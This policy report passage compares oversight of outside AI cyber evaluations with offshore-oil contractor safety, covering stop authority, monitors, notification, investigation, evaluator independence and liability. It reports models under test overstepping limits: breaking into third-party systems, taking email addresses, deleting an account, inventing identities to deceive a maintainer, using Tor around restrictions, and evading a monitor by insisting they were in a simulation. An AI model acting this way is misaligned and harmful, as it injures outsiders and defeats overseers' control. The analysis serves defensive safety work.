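The rule for two connected tests comes from the UK AISI case. The institute could hardly have run its agents one at a time, because 122 runs of ten hours each would take 51 days. Letting agents download tools but not log in or post anything would remove the easiest ways for them to leave things for one another, though a model may still be able to hide data in an ordinary request.

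This matrix would not have caught the fault at Irregular if the coordinator had relied on what people believed about the network. The coordinator would have recorded the tests as offline, and the matrix gives "yes" for two offline tests. The entry for each test should come from its latest isolation check, and a test without a current result should count as connected to the internet.

A coordinator at one evaluator also can't see tests running at another, though agents from the two might still meet on a public website. A developer can keep a list of all outside tests of its own models and avoid having two with internet access run at once. When the agents belong to different developers and run at different evaluators, nobody currently appears to have the whole schedule, so each evaluator has to limit what its own agents can leave on public sites.

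## Monitoring, stopping and reporting

Checks made before a test cannot guarantee that the model will not reach outsiders, especially when the test deliberately allows internet access. If it does, people have to notice, stop the run and warn whoever was affected. Any worker on an oil rig who sees something wrong can start this process, but an evaluation that runs overnight may have nobody watching.

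### Who may stop a job

In 2013, three years after the Macondo blowout, the US offshore regulator added stop-work authority to its safety rule. Anyone on a facility, including contractors' staff, may stop work or refuse a task that poses an imminent danger of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. The operator's procedures must let them do so "without fear of reprisal". Whoever receives a stop-work order must obey it immediately. The person in charge of the job must make sure the work stops in an orderly way, because abandoning a half-finished well operation can also be dangerous.

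Work resumes only when the person with ultimate work authority decides that the danger has passed or never existed. The operator must record that decision in writing. Everyone must always know who holds this authority, including when it changes hands. If a rig is attached to a platform, one person must hold it over both.

Anyone who is worried can stop a job, and one named person decides when it restarts. Neither has to wait for consensus, unlike the group on the Macondo rig, which discussed its pressure test until everyone agreed.

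It's less clear how often contractors' staff use this right. In a survey of Transocean's workers a few weeks before the Macondo blowout, described by the presidential commission, 46% of crew members felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The survey predates the 2013 rule, and it asked about other people's fears, so it doesn't show how many workers kept quiet. But a contractor's worker has more to lose than an employee, because a client can ask the contractor not to send him back, without dismissing anyone. Habit may matter as much as fear. About a third of the fitters in Riley and Weyman's survey would probably carry on if they were unsure what their permit covered.

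If an evaluator's engineer halts a batch of runs, the firm may miss its deadline and perhaps lose a client. The developer can make stopping easier by agreeing beforehand that a stop made in good faith extends the deadline. It could also ask how many stops the evaluator made last year. If there were none in thousands of runs, staff are probably either not monitoring the runs or afraid to stop them.

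### A test that runs overnight

The authority to stop work is of little use when nobody is monitoring the runs. A model in Irregular's environment broke into third-party systems in January, and Anthropic found out in August. UK AISI's alarm went off after three days. Its staff then stopped every run within an hour, isolated the machines and, according to UK AISI, disabled internal access to the most capable models.

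A model can do a lot of harm in an hour, which is a quick response time for people. In Anthropic's published timeline of the most aggressive Opus 4.7 run, the model found the real company at about action 1,816 of 2,074, began downloading users' email addresses at action 1,841 and deleted an account at about action 1,911. The incident runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. If the actions were evenly spaced, the download began roughly 7 to 25 minutes after the model found the company, and the deletion came roughly 30 to 90 minutes after. A duty officer who needed 30 minutes to wake up, log in and understand the alarm would have been too late to protect the email addresses.

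Software therefore has to stop the run, and a person can then decide whether to restart it. The run should also stop if the monitor crashes or if nobody acknowledges an alarm within a few minutes. Stopping a run is much less disruptive than stopping a drilling job, because the evaluator can freeze the virtual machines, which also preserves the evidence, and later continue from the same point. The evaluator should record stopped runs separately, since scoring them as failures would make the model look less capable than it is.

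An orderly stop also includes cleaning up whatever the model has left outside its environment, because its code, accounts and credentials remain usable while the run is frozen.

The model should be able to stop the work too. In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. The model recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to abort, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the harness. It tried to give up seven more times. It also attacked a third party's machine, which it took to be part of the exercise. The session ended only when the model reached its token limit. A working abort command that also alerted a person would probably have prevented this break-in. An evaluator can test such a command in seconds before a batch begins.

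### What each organisation can see

When a test runs on the evaluator's machines, the developer can see everything that passes through its API, including the prompt, the model's reasoning, the commands it issues and the results the harness sends back. But the developer may not be able to tell whether an address in a command belongs to the simulated network or to a real company. Anthropic notes that in the research model's case, it may be hard to tell from the transcript alone that the model caused any harm.

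The evaluator can see the network traffic, including where each connection goes and how much data it carries. That's enough to spot a problem in an offline test, where nothing should leave, but it reveals much less in a connected test because encryption usually hides the content. A visit to GitHub to download a tool can look much like a visit to submit malicious code. UK AISI explains that its alarm went off because an agent used Tor to get round some of GitHub's restrictions. If the agent had kept to ordinary connections, the institute might have taken longer to notice.

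The evaluator may also have the transcripts, though developers sometimes hide a model's reasoning from outsiders. UK AISI could have read its agents' commands, but it had no monitor reading them during the runs.

A theft at an evaluator shows how both organisations can miss a problem when they don't compare records. METR (2026) describes how attackers stole one of its API keys in March 2026 and used about $600,000 worth of access to public models over three weeks. METR's evaluations normally use a lot of text and produce many spurious errors, so the extra usage didn't look strange. The developer had provided the access for free, so no bill revealed the theft. The developer could presumably see the key's usage, but it learned of the theft from METR. The theft would have stood out if they had compared that usage with METR's record of the tests it was running.

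During an evaluation, software can check that every outgoing connection matches a command in the transcript and a destination the two organisations have approved. The lead party should run this check. If the developer leads, the evaluator needs to send it only the connections' addresses and times, which reveal little about how the challenge works. If the evaluator leads, the developer can send the commands without the model's reasoning.

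### Alarms in a test full of hacking

Irregular points out that most existing monitors flag a model's legitimate actions in a hacking test, because those actions are attacks. Anthropic's results support this. When it ran the cyber filters from its released models on transcripts of the three July incidents, each filter flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, which would be more than 800 alarms in a run of 2,000 turns. Many of the flagged turns came from before the model reached the internet.

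People who receive many false alarms start to ignore real ones. Something similar happened in Anthropic's model training, where automated monitors flagged faulty practice tasks and human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false positives. According to Anthropic, this kept some flawed tasks in use longer than they should have been.

Alarms are also less reliable when the problem is rare. Suppose a monitor catches every run that goes astray and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If one run in 10,000 goes astray, the upper limit of Irregular's rate, the monitor will raise about 101 alarms in 10,000 runs, and only one will be real. But at UK AISI, 10 of the 122 runs went astray. The same monitor would have raised about 11 alarms, and 10 would have been real. Irregular's difficulty is therefore a poor reason to leave a capable model with an open connection unmonitored, because alarms are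 much more likely to be real in that case.

### What Anthropic's monitors caught

After the incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that monitors its internal cyber evaluations as they run. It checks whether a model is aggressively probing its environment, trying to escape or unexpectedly getting internet access. If it detects any of these, it blocks the command before the harness can execute it, ends the task and alerts a person.

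Anthropic also asks outside evaluators to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity continuously. The monitor must have a description of the exercise's scope, and it should alert a person and end the run if the run leaves that scope. This requirement is weaker than Anthropic's internal arrangement because it doesn't call for blocking an out-of-scope command before it runs. A single command can publish a malicious package, so evaluators should block such commands before they run wherever they can.

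Anthropic ran several monitors on the transcripts of the July incidents to see whether they would have caught the behaviours involved. It reports that the new live monitors catch these behaviours reliably. The table shows the results for two others: auto mode, a filter in Anthropic's coding product that approves or blocks each action, and a monitor that uses Claude Opus 4.8 to review transcripts after a run and judge what the model did.

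| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Blocked 66% of actions | Blocked 55% | Blocked 7% |
| After-the-fact monitor | Flagged about 1%; would probably have missed the incident | Flagged about 50% during the attack | Flagged the incident, but only because the model described the harm |
| The same monitor without the model's reasoning | Flagged about 50% | Not reported | Apparently flagged nothing |

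The after-the-fact monitor missed the Mythos 5 case because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the model's actions as allowed. Similarly, at Macondo, the crew confidently explained a failed test as the "bladder effect", which helped get the test accepted as a pass.

Hiding the reasoning from the monitor would have fixed this, but the monitor would then probably have missed the research model, because the only evidence against that model was in its reasoning. An evaluator should run one monitor that sees the reasoning and one that doesn't, and treat an alarm from either as a reason to stop.

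The live monitors' results are encouraging, but Anthropic built them after the incidents, when it already knew what to look for. It doesn't report how often the monitors raise false alarms in ordinary hacking tests. A monitor that looks for escapes and unexpected internet access would also have been less useful in UK AISI's test, where the agents didn't escape and were supposed to be online. That test needed a monitor that could recognise a fake identity or an unauthorised account.

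Blocking one action and letting the model continue is riskier than ending the run. In limited replays, Mythos 5 often responded to a block by trying a similar action another way. Opus 4.7 was easier to redirect. It acted against the real company's site in about 69% of unmodified replays, in 23% when the site had a banner prohibiting access, and in none when the operator told it that access was not permitted. An evaluator won't know in advance whether a new model will behave more like Mythos 5 or Opus 4.7.

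### Telling the people who need to know

In both 2026 cases, important notifications came late. Anthropic told Irregular four days after finding the first suspicious transcripts. Telling Irregular immediately would have let it check its network for every customer before the weekend. UK AISI waited six days before telling OpenAI, and during that time OpenAI could not warn anyone else testing the same model.

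The table lists a proposed notification chain that a developer and an evaluator could agree on before a test. The time limits are suggestions and do not come from an existing standard. Unless the table gives another starting point, each limit runs from the first credible alarm, because waiting for proof makes notices late.

| Whom to tell | Time limit | Who calls | What to tell them |
|---|---|---|---|
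| The other party's duty officer | 15 minutes | Whoever receives the alarm | Which model and run, what happened and whether the run has stopped |
| A platform such as GitHub or PyPI | One hour after finding something the model left there | Evaluator | Which code and accounts to remove |
| The evaluator's other clients with the same network or challenge | Four hours | Evaluator | The suspected fault and advice to stop, without naming the first client |
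| Victims | 24 hours after identifying them; immediately if the model has working credentials | Lead party | What the model read, took or changed, and whom to contact |
| Authorities | 24 hours, or any shorter deadline in law | Lead party, with a copy to the other party | A short first notice, with corrections to follow |

In the table, the evaluator's other clients come before most victims because their tests may still be running and creating new victims. Some clients will pause their tests for a false alarm. If this happens often, the evaluator could limit early warnings to clients on the affected network.

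Victims can be hard to reach. Anthropic initially managed to contact only two of its three victims. UK AISI went through GitHub, which helped it remove what the agents had left and notify the users the agents had approached. Platforms often have contact details that an evaluator lacks, so it makes sense to contact them early. The lead party should be the one to contact victims, so that a small company doesn't have to reconcile two accounts of what happened to its data.

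Authorities need to know which facts are provisional. After the July disclosure, the US congressman Greg Casar led a demand for information from Anthropic. In a follow-up letter, his office complained of incomplete answers and asked whether Anthropic could now confirm that its three incidents were the only ones; there was a fourth. An organisation should therefore state in its first notice what it has searched as well as what it has found.

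The parties also need to agree in advance on who may see the transcripts. Irregular recommends a framework for this. A transcript can contain a victim's personal data, working passwords, an unreleased model's reasoning and the solution to a challenge that the evaluator wants to use again. METR puts information about a developer's internal incidents in its most sensitive category, alongside details of how the developer builds and trains its models. Without an agreement, staff may have to ask lawyers about each file before sharing it, and a stolen password could still be used during that delay.

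The simplest agreement would give each group what it needs to act. A victim would receive every command and result that concerned its systems. Other clients would receive the times, addresses and description of the fault. The developer and the evaluator would each keep a complete copy, and an investigator could read everything. The agreement should also list where the transcripts are, because Anthropic's first search missed a whole set of them.

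### Investigation afterwards

The organisations involved in an incident know the most about it, but they have reasons to blame each other or the model. After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic and UK AISI turned to METR. On 28 July, METR had outlined how outsiders could investigate an AI agent that acts against human intent, including which questions to answer, what access they might need and how to share their findings.

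Such an investigation can be quick. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out five weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined how OpenAI's agents had coordinated a days-long hack through a message board they were not supposed to have.

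The investigation of the Irregular incidents is taking longer. In September, Anthropic announced an agreement with METR that covers all four incidents. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The initial term was eight weeks, but Anthropic said METR could have as much time as it needed. METR does not appear to have published its findings as of early December.

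Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on 23 October alongside a report on UK AISI's website that Anthropic calls independent. The report may be independent of Anthropic, but if it came from UK AISI, it would not be independent of the organisation that ran the test.

An investigator's access matters less if the company it investigates can suppress the result. METR's terms with Anthropic have improved in this respect. Anthropic could veto METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or redact any part of it, though it made no redactions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended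 on the redacted material.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a more open arrangement in October, giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian news article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that the team has six researchers, who get company laptops and office space. They can publish assessments of incidents without a veto from Anthropic. The company can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

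These are good terms, but METR still lacks the independence of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. Congress set up the board as a separate federal agency whose members the president appoints and the Senate confirms. It cannot fine companies, but it can investigate without an invitation and demand documents and testimony from every firm involved. Transocean challenged the board's subpoenas over Macondo in court and lost.

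METR depends on AI companies for access. The Decoder reports that it has run pilot projects with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and that it works with UK AISI. It therefore has relationships with every developer in the Irregular case. It also uses free access to models, as the stolen credits showed, and it let several AI companies read its account of that theft before publication, which led to minor wording changes. None of this suggests that METR would hide a finding, but a harsh report could lead companies to withdraw access that it needs for other work.

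The board's own weakness is that it is slow. Its final report on Macondo came out six years after the blowout, and a report on an AI evaluation that took that long would describe models that were no longer in use.

The more serious limit on METR's investigation is that an agreement with Anthropic can give METR access only to Anthropic's records. To find out whether Irregular misconfigured its network or misunderstood what its customers wanted, an investigator would need Irregular's settings, emails and logs, and would need to know what it told the other three developers. An investigator could obtain all of this with a subpoena. Without one, the developer and the evaluator would have to agree before the test to both open their records to the same investigator after a serious incident.

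## Controlling how evaluators work without controlling what they find

The main objection to treating evaluators like contractors is that a developer could abuse the controls borrowed from industry. These controls would let it refuse to switch on the API keys, stop a run, or turn an evaluator away for failing a safety check. A refinery can hold the same powers over its contractors with little risk of abuse, because it wants their work finished. A developer may be less keen to see an evaluation finished if the report could delay a product.

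### How a safety rule could silence an evaluator

Suppose an evaluator has five days with an unreleased model and finds a dangerous ability on the third day. The developer then notices an unexplained connection in its logs and stops the test. The alarm may be genuine, but if the developer takes two days to investigate, the access runs out and the evaluator has to publish an incomplete result, even though nobody has censored the findings.

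A developer could also insist on a scope so narrow that the model is never tested on a hard target, or not invite the evaluator back. It can already do these things, because most outside testing is voluntary. Safety rules would mainly give it a respectable reason for doing them. In July, Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations, internal and outside, and it later resumed the outside ones only with evaluators that committed to its new practices. It had good grounds, but a company with worse motives could use the same power.

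The opposite worry, that evaluators have too little oversight, is at least as serious. UK AISI was the most independent evaluator in the 2026 incidents, with no paying client and no orders from a developer. Its test was also the one in which a model invented identities to deceive a software maintainer. The institute's independence did not protect the maintainer and may even have added to the risk, because an evaluator that answers to nobody has one fewer person checking whether its network is safe.

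Both worries ease if the developer can control how a test runs but not what the evaluator finds. For example, someone can check whether traffic leaves a sandbox without seeing the results, because that doesn't depend on the model's score. The evaluator should still choose the tasks, score and interpret the results, and write the report.

Some rules about how evaluators work also affect what they find. A model tested without internet access may seem less capable than it would be in the hands of a real attacker, and a low score usually suits the developer. The evaluator may have to accept the restriction, but it should be free to say in its report how the restriction affected the result.

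### What AEF-1 protects

Evaluators have already written a standard to protect their findings, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, with an accompanying checklist. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators that the non-profit Transluce founded and chairs, published the standard on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. One condition reads: "The system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." Another requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest.

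SecureBio is a non-governmental evaluator that tests whether models could help someone cause a biological disaster. It helped write AEF-1 and has published how it meets the standard.

| Subject in AEF-1 | What SecureBio does |
|---|---|
| Access and resources | Asks for models close to their release version, and also for versions without safety filters; says in its public report if access was inadequate |
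| Conflicts of interest | Sometimes asks developers to cover its costs, but never accepts money that depends on the result; discloses funding |
| Control of the analysis | Chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions |
| Methods and results | Publishes which tests it ran, with which tools and settings, and for how long it had access |
| Sensitive information | Lets developers identify confidential business information for redaction, but not remove unfavourable findings; says whether redactions affect its conclusions |

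SecureBio also goes beyond the standard. It publishes its own report alongside the developer's, so that the developer can't quote its findings out of context, and it keeps some test questions from everyone outside the organisation.

These five headings don't cover isolating a test, limiting what a model may attack or warning a victim. The closest rule is the one on sensitive information, which SecureBio uses to withhold dangerous biological details. SecureBio also reserves the right to decline an evaluation if the protections against harmful use of its tests are inadequate. These measures may be enough for much biological testing, where the main danger is what people learn from the results. But a cyber evaluator could apparently satisfy every heading while its sandbox was connected to the internet.

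The same gap appears in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about external evaluators who work inside a developer with access similar to its employees'. It calls for editorial control, limited redactions and protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report. It was published in September, after the Irregular and UK AISI incidents, yet its conditions don't cover how evaluators should keep their own tests from harming outsiders.

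Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticizes AEF-1's checklist for asking only whether evaluation staff work for the developer at the time of the test, which misses people who have just left or are discussing a job there. One member of METR's team was in talks with Anthropic about a job while assessing the company, and METR still correctly answered "No" to that question. Bak-Coleman appears to have learned this from METR's own disclosures, so METR was more open than the checklist required. Scientific journals commonly ask about earlier years as well, and *PNAS*, for example, asks about the previous 48 months.

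The standard also requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's ownership stake, but it does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. There is no public sign that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Still, a developer that can disqualify evaluators for poor safety could be tempted to look harder at one funded by a rival. Bak-Coleman describes a gentler rule from American heart associations, which lets an expert with ties to a competing product join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

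### The RUSI access–risk matrix

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert wrote their framework for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They start from the developer's problem, which is that evaluators need access to some of its most valuable secrets. They drew on three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts in all, some of whom worked for developers. Participants reviewed drafts in early 2026. Google supported the project, and they thank Omer Nevo, Irregular's technology chief, among others.

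The matrix rates kinds of access, from sending prompts to changing a model's internals, by how much they contribute to risks such as theft of the model or of an evaluator's credentials. A rating is high if the attack would be much harder without that access, medium if the access helps but isn't the main route, and low if it contributes only indirectly. Permission to change a model's internals gets the most worrying ratings, because someone could remove its safety training or plant a hidden behaviour. Sending prompts is mostly rated low or medium, but high for getting round safeguards. The ratings are expert judgements, presented in the paper as indicative.

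One row of the matrix covers tools and network access, the kind of access that caused the trouble in 2026. It rates attacks through outside content as a medium risk and intruders who keep their access as a high one. Accidental exposure and the use of a model to cause real-world harm are marked "N/A", because the paper defines the first as leaking information about the model and assumes a malicious person in the second. The paper also describes a third kind of risk, in which the model itself misbehaves, but largely leaves it aside. A developer that used the matrix to decide what to worry about in the Irregular tests would therefore have focused on theft rather than the model's own behavior.

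The proposed technical, procedural and contractual protections include keys that expire automatically, session logging, security training, prompt breach notification and legal protection for good-faith research. The paper assigns every technical measure to the developer and nearly everything else to both parties jointly. It assigns no measure to the evaluator alone, although only the evaluator can secure a network it runs itself.

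The measure most relevant to independence is a mandatory security assessment of an evaluator before it gets access. The paper makes this a joint responsibility but doesn't say who decides whether the evaluator has passed or what it can do if it fails. In practice the developer would decide, because it controls access. The paper acknowledges that security concerns can shut evaluators out, and it cites research warning that overly strict access policies could concentrate power and hold back important research. It proposes a common standard in response, which would at least make unusual demands easier to spot.

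### How industry qualifies contractors

Industrial clients have made similar assessments for decades. Before letting a contractor bid, a client typically sends it a questionnaire about its safety procedures, training, insurance and past accidents. For riskier work, the client may also interview managers, audit the firm's systems and inspect one of its current jobs. Many clients now pay an outside company to collect the paperwork, so a contractor doesn't have to send the same answers to each client.

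Injury rates are influential because they are easy to compare. In the United States, the usual figure is the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours, roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year. But it is a poor measure of a small firm's safety. Suppose two contractors each employ 50 people, and one averages two injuries a year while the other averages one. If injuries occur independently, the more dangerous firm will report fewer injuries than the safer one in about 18% of years, and the two will tie in another 21%. A client that compares one year's figures will identify the safer firm only about 61% of the time.

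The figure is even worse at predicting disasters. When the Deepwater Horizon exploded, it had gone seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day of work. In the John Gray study, the plant with the lowest injury rates screened contractors strictly before they could bid, but its experienced workforce may explain those rates just as well.

An evaluator's incident record would be less informative than either. Anthropic's first search found about one bad run in 23,500. At that rate, an evaluator with an open network would have an 88% chance of a clean record after 3,000 runs. Incidents would also appear in the record only if somebody had looked for them. Irregular had experience and well-known customers, so it would probably have passed any questionnaire in early 2026.

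So developers should qualify evaluators on what they can demonstrate. An evaluator could set up its sandbox with a harmless program in place of the model, show that nothing gets out, and then respond to a trial alarm. The assessor could secretly open one connection and see whether the evaluator finds it. These tests take about a day and don't require anyone to look at the evaluator's past findings.

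### Separating the verifier from the operator

Someone other than the developer could run that demonstration. There is a precedent in British offshore law, which requires independent verification of equipment that could cause a major accident if it failed or that is meant to limit one, such as fire pumps and the valves that seal a well. The duty holder lists this equipment, and an independent and competent person comments on the list and examines the equipment against an agreed scheme. The duty holder must record any reservations the verifier has.

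The verifier can't have been responsible for the equipment in any way that might compromise their objectivity, and must be sufficiently separate from the managers who run it. But the duty holder still chooses the verifier and normally pays them. The arrangement relies on separate roles and on written reservations that a regulator can read later.

An AI evaluation needs one verifier for how dangerous the model is and another for whether the test is safe. The evaluator verifies the model's danger, and the developer is like the platform operator. But the evaluator operates the hazardous equipment during the test, so someone else needs to verify that the test is safe. The developer is a poor choice because it cares about how dangerous the model is found to be. A security firm with no interest in the score could inspect the sandbox, watch the isolation test and report only whether the network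 was closed.

This would answer much of the objection. The developer would hold back its keys if the verifier reported a fault, and would have no reason to inspect the tasks or the transcripts. It would also protect the confidentiality of the evaluator's tests, which the bridging document and the permit could threaten. SecureBio doesn't give developers the solutions to its private tasks, and it bars them from training on any part of its tests. A developer that reviewed every prompt and every proof that a challenge is solvable would learn a good deal about the tests and their solutions. The safety verifier could check those items instead and tell the developer that they were in order.

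The verifier would still have its own conflicts of interest. A firm that hopes to sell other services to the developer may be reluctant to approve a test the developer dislikes, while one paid by the evaluator may approve it too quickly. Splitting the fee between the developer and the evaluator helps a little, as does choosing the verifier before anyone knows which model will be tested.

### Rules for stopping a test

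Even with a separate verifier, the developer must be able to cut off its model immediately in an emergency, because an attack could be over before a dispute about the developer's motives is settled. Safeguards against misuse of this power have to be written into the agreement beforehand or applied afterwards.

The most useful safeguard is to set the rules before the test and apply them to every evaluator and to the developer's own staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends agreeing on an evaluator's access rights before a review starts, partly so that the developer can't restrict them when a worrying finding appears. The same agreement should state the grounds for stopping a test. A developer that has to stop its internal tests on the same evidence has a reason not to set the threshold too low. Anthropic already follows its own cyber practices.

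Rules that apply to all evaluators can still affect them unequally. A requirement for a guarded building or a round-the-clock security team, for example, would exclude a university group but barely affect a large firm. Developers will also need to change rules quickly when a model escapes a sandbox in a new way. An emergency rule could apply to all evaluators immediately and expire after a few weeks unless the developer publicly justifies it.

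After a stop, the developer should give written reasons within a day, naming the connection, command or fault that led to it. The evaluator should be free to publish that the stop happened and its own view of the reasons. The terms on redactions for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) are a model for this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers, but METR was free to report the removal. Readers therefore know that the report is missing evidence they can't check.

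Written reasons won't help much if the evaluator has lost its time with the model, so the agreement should add the length of any stop to the access period. If the developer releases the model before the evaluator has recovered that time, it should state in the system card that the test is incomplete and why. These rules remove most of the advantage of raising a false alarm and place very little burden on an honest developer. They wouldn't help if the developer ignored the finished report. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions about frontier development.

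### Appeals and outside certification

Disqualification is more serious than a stop because it affects every later test. An evaluator should be able to appeal to someone who is neither a developer nor a competitor. The ban could stand during the appeal if there is a real danger to outsiders. But the decision would have to come within a week or two, because otherwise the model will already be on sale.

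It is hard to say who would hear the appeal. The AI Evaluator Forum represents evaluators, so a developer could reasonably object to it. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the forum's twelve members are also closely tied to the AI industry through their funders and staff. Such ties make the forum an awkward judge of a dispute between its members and the companies they depend on, though they don't show that any finding was wrong. The Frontier Model Forum belongs to the developers. UK AISI has the expertise, but it is also an evaluator and has had an incident of its own.

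The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a new body to accredit and fund evaluators, since developers currently choose the firms that assess them. The body could also hear appeals, but it would then be reviewing its own accreditation decisions, and an evaluator in a dispute with it could lose both its accreditation and its income. A separate panel would be better for hearing appeals.

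In the American offshore industry, an accredited outside firm audits each operator's safety management system, and a separate organisation, not the operator, accredits the auditors. That organisation grew out of the oil industry's own trade association, so the extra layer is less independent than it sounds. In Europe, the AI Office's workshop report *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* begins to collect views on what makes an evaluator qualified and independent.

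For AI tests, a certificate should cover only how safely an evaluator works: how it isolates, monitors and stops tests, and how it gives notice. If it also covered the quality of the evaluator's methods, the certifier would gain influence over the findings. The certificate should expire after about a year, or sooner if the evaluator moves to a new network or starts testing much stronger models. A developer that accepts certificates could still run an automatic isolation check before each batch of tests, but it would no longer have an excuse to repeat the whole assessment whenever it disliked an evaluator.

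Certified evaluators still depend on developers to invite them, and an evaluator that hopes for access next year may soften this year's report without being asked. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) treats an evaluator's independence as depending on the arrangements it works under, and calls for written access terms that last several years and cover renewal. Under a three-year agreement, a developer could still stop an unsafe test, but it couldn't drop the evaluator after a harsh report without publicly breaking the agreement.

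### What small evaluators can afford

All this costs money. Staffing one duty post day and night takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time employees even without allowing for leave. A group of six researchers can't provide that and also do research. If every evaluator had to meet the standard of a large cyber firm, the safety rules would reduce the number of independent evaluators without any developer intending it.

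The rules should therefore depend on how hazardous the test is. A team that asks a model questions about chemistry, without giving it tools or network access, needs little more than secure storage. Even a small team needs the full set of controls if it gives a model hacking tools and switches off its filters. It might rent a sealed test range from a larger evaluator or a public body, with staff who watch several tests at once. Working on the developer's machines would be cheaper, but the developer could see the tasks and would run the network the tasks depend on.

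Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that frontier companies pay into a common fund, because charitable support is unpredictable and too small. The fund could also pay for shared ranges and safety verifiers. The plan's proposal that the Frontier Model Forum start the fund is practical, but a fund that developers control could cut off an evaluator's funding as easily as a single client could. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats collecting the money and distributing it as separate tasks, and different people should probably handle each.

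### Secrets about unreleased models

Developers also have good reasons to keep quiet about models they haven't released, since a competitor could learn a lot from a description of how a new model was trained or what it does best. But an evaluator needs to know something about a model to choose a suitable sandbox for it.

Most of the developers' secrets have little to do with safety. An evaluator needs to know whether the model has escaped from a sandbox in internal tests, whether it can find unknown software flaws, how long it can work unaided, and which of its filters are off. The developer could put these facts on one page and share it only with the people who run the test, which would reveal nothing about the training method. If that is still too sensitive, the developer could specify a level of containment and show the supporting evidence to the safety verifier.

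A developer that withholds a hazard should also lose the right to punish an evaluator for being unprepared for it. Otherwise, the developer could keep the model's abilities secret, wait for the sandbox to fail and then disqualify the evaluator for poor safety. One sentence in the agreement could establish this rule, and the safety verifier's copy of the developer's hazard page would show what the developer and the evaluator each knew.

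## Contracts, liability and regulation

The controls described so far aim to prevent accidents. If one happens anyway, the party that pays for the damage need not be the one that was responsible for preventing it. At Macondo, Transocean's crew operated the rig, but the drilling contract made BP pay other people's claims for oil that escaped from below the surface of the sea. A contract that separates these responsibilities must still require the party that won't pay to take care.

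### Each side bears its own losses

Offshore oil companies and their contractors often use a knock-for-knock indemnity. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses or legal claims. Under knock-for-knock, the oil company and its contractor each pay for injuries to their own workers and damage to their own property, whoever caused the accident. If one of the contractor's workers sues the oil company, the contractor covers that claim too.

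Suppose an accident costs the contractor $50 million and the oil company $25 million. The table shows what each would pay under fault-based liability and under knock-for-knock.

| Who caused the accident | If fault decides | Under knock-for-knock |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Contractor $75m, oil company nothing | Contractor $50m, oil company $25m |
| Oil company | Contractor nothing, oil company $75m | Contractor $50m, oil company $25m |

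Under knock-for-knock, the companies can divide the bill without arguing about who was careless. They also need only $75 million of insurance between them. If liability depended on fault, they would need $150 million, because either company might have to pay $75 million.

However, the clause can make a firm less careful. Suppose the contractor could spend $2 million a year to reduce the yearly chance of this accident from 5% to 2%. That would reduce the two firms' combined losses by an average of $2.25 million a year (3% of $75 million). If the firm at fault paid for all the losses, the contractor would keep the whole saving and would have good reason to spend the money. Under knock-for-knock, it would save only $1.5 million a year (3% of $50 million), so it probably would not.

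Christopher Evans defended these clauses in a 2010 article that the court in the Macondo case later quoted. He argued that both firms have an equal incentive to make the workplace safe, because either may have to pay for an accident it didn't cause. The example above suggests this is too optimistic. He argued more convincingly that the clauses let firms cooperate on safety rules without worrying that whoever is responsible for a rule will carry more of the blame if someone breaks it. This matters for AI evaluations, where several of the 2026 failures were checks that nobody was responsible for. An evaluator may be reluctant to take responsibility for a check if doing so makes it liable for everything that goes wrong.

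### What the court decided about Macondo

The contract for the Deepwater Horizon also divided responsibility for claims from outsiders. Transocean took responsibility for pollution that started on or above the water's surface, such as a fuel spill from the rig, and BP took responsibility for the rest. After the blowout, the two companies disagreed about how much BP had promised to cover. *Order and Reasons* (2012), from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, settled much of the dispute.

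| Loss | Who bears it |
|---|---|
| Deaths and injuries among Transocean's crew, and the loss of the rig | Transocean, as it accepted |
| Outsiders' claims for compensation for pollution from below the surface | BP, even if Transocean was grossly negligent |
| Punitive damages against Transocean | Transocean |
| Civil penalties against Transocean under the Clean Water Act | Transocean |

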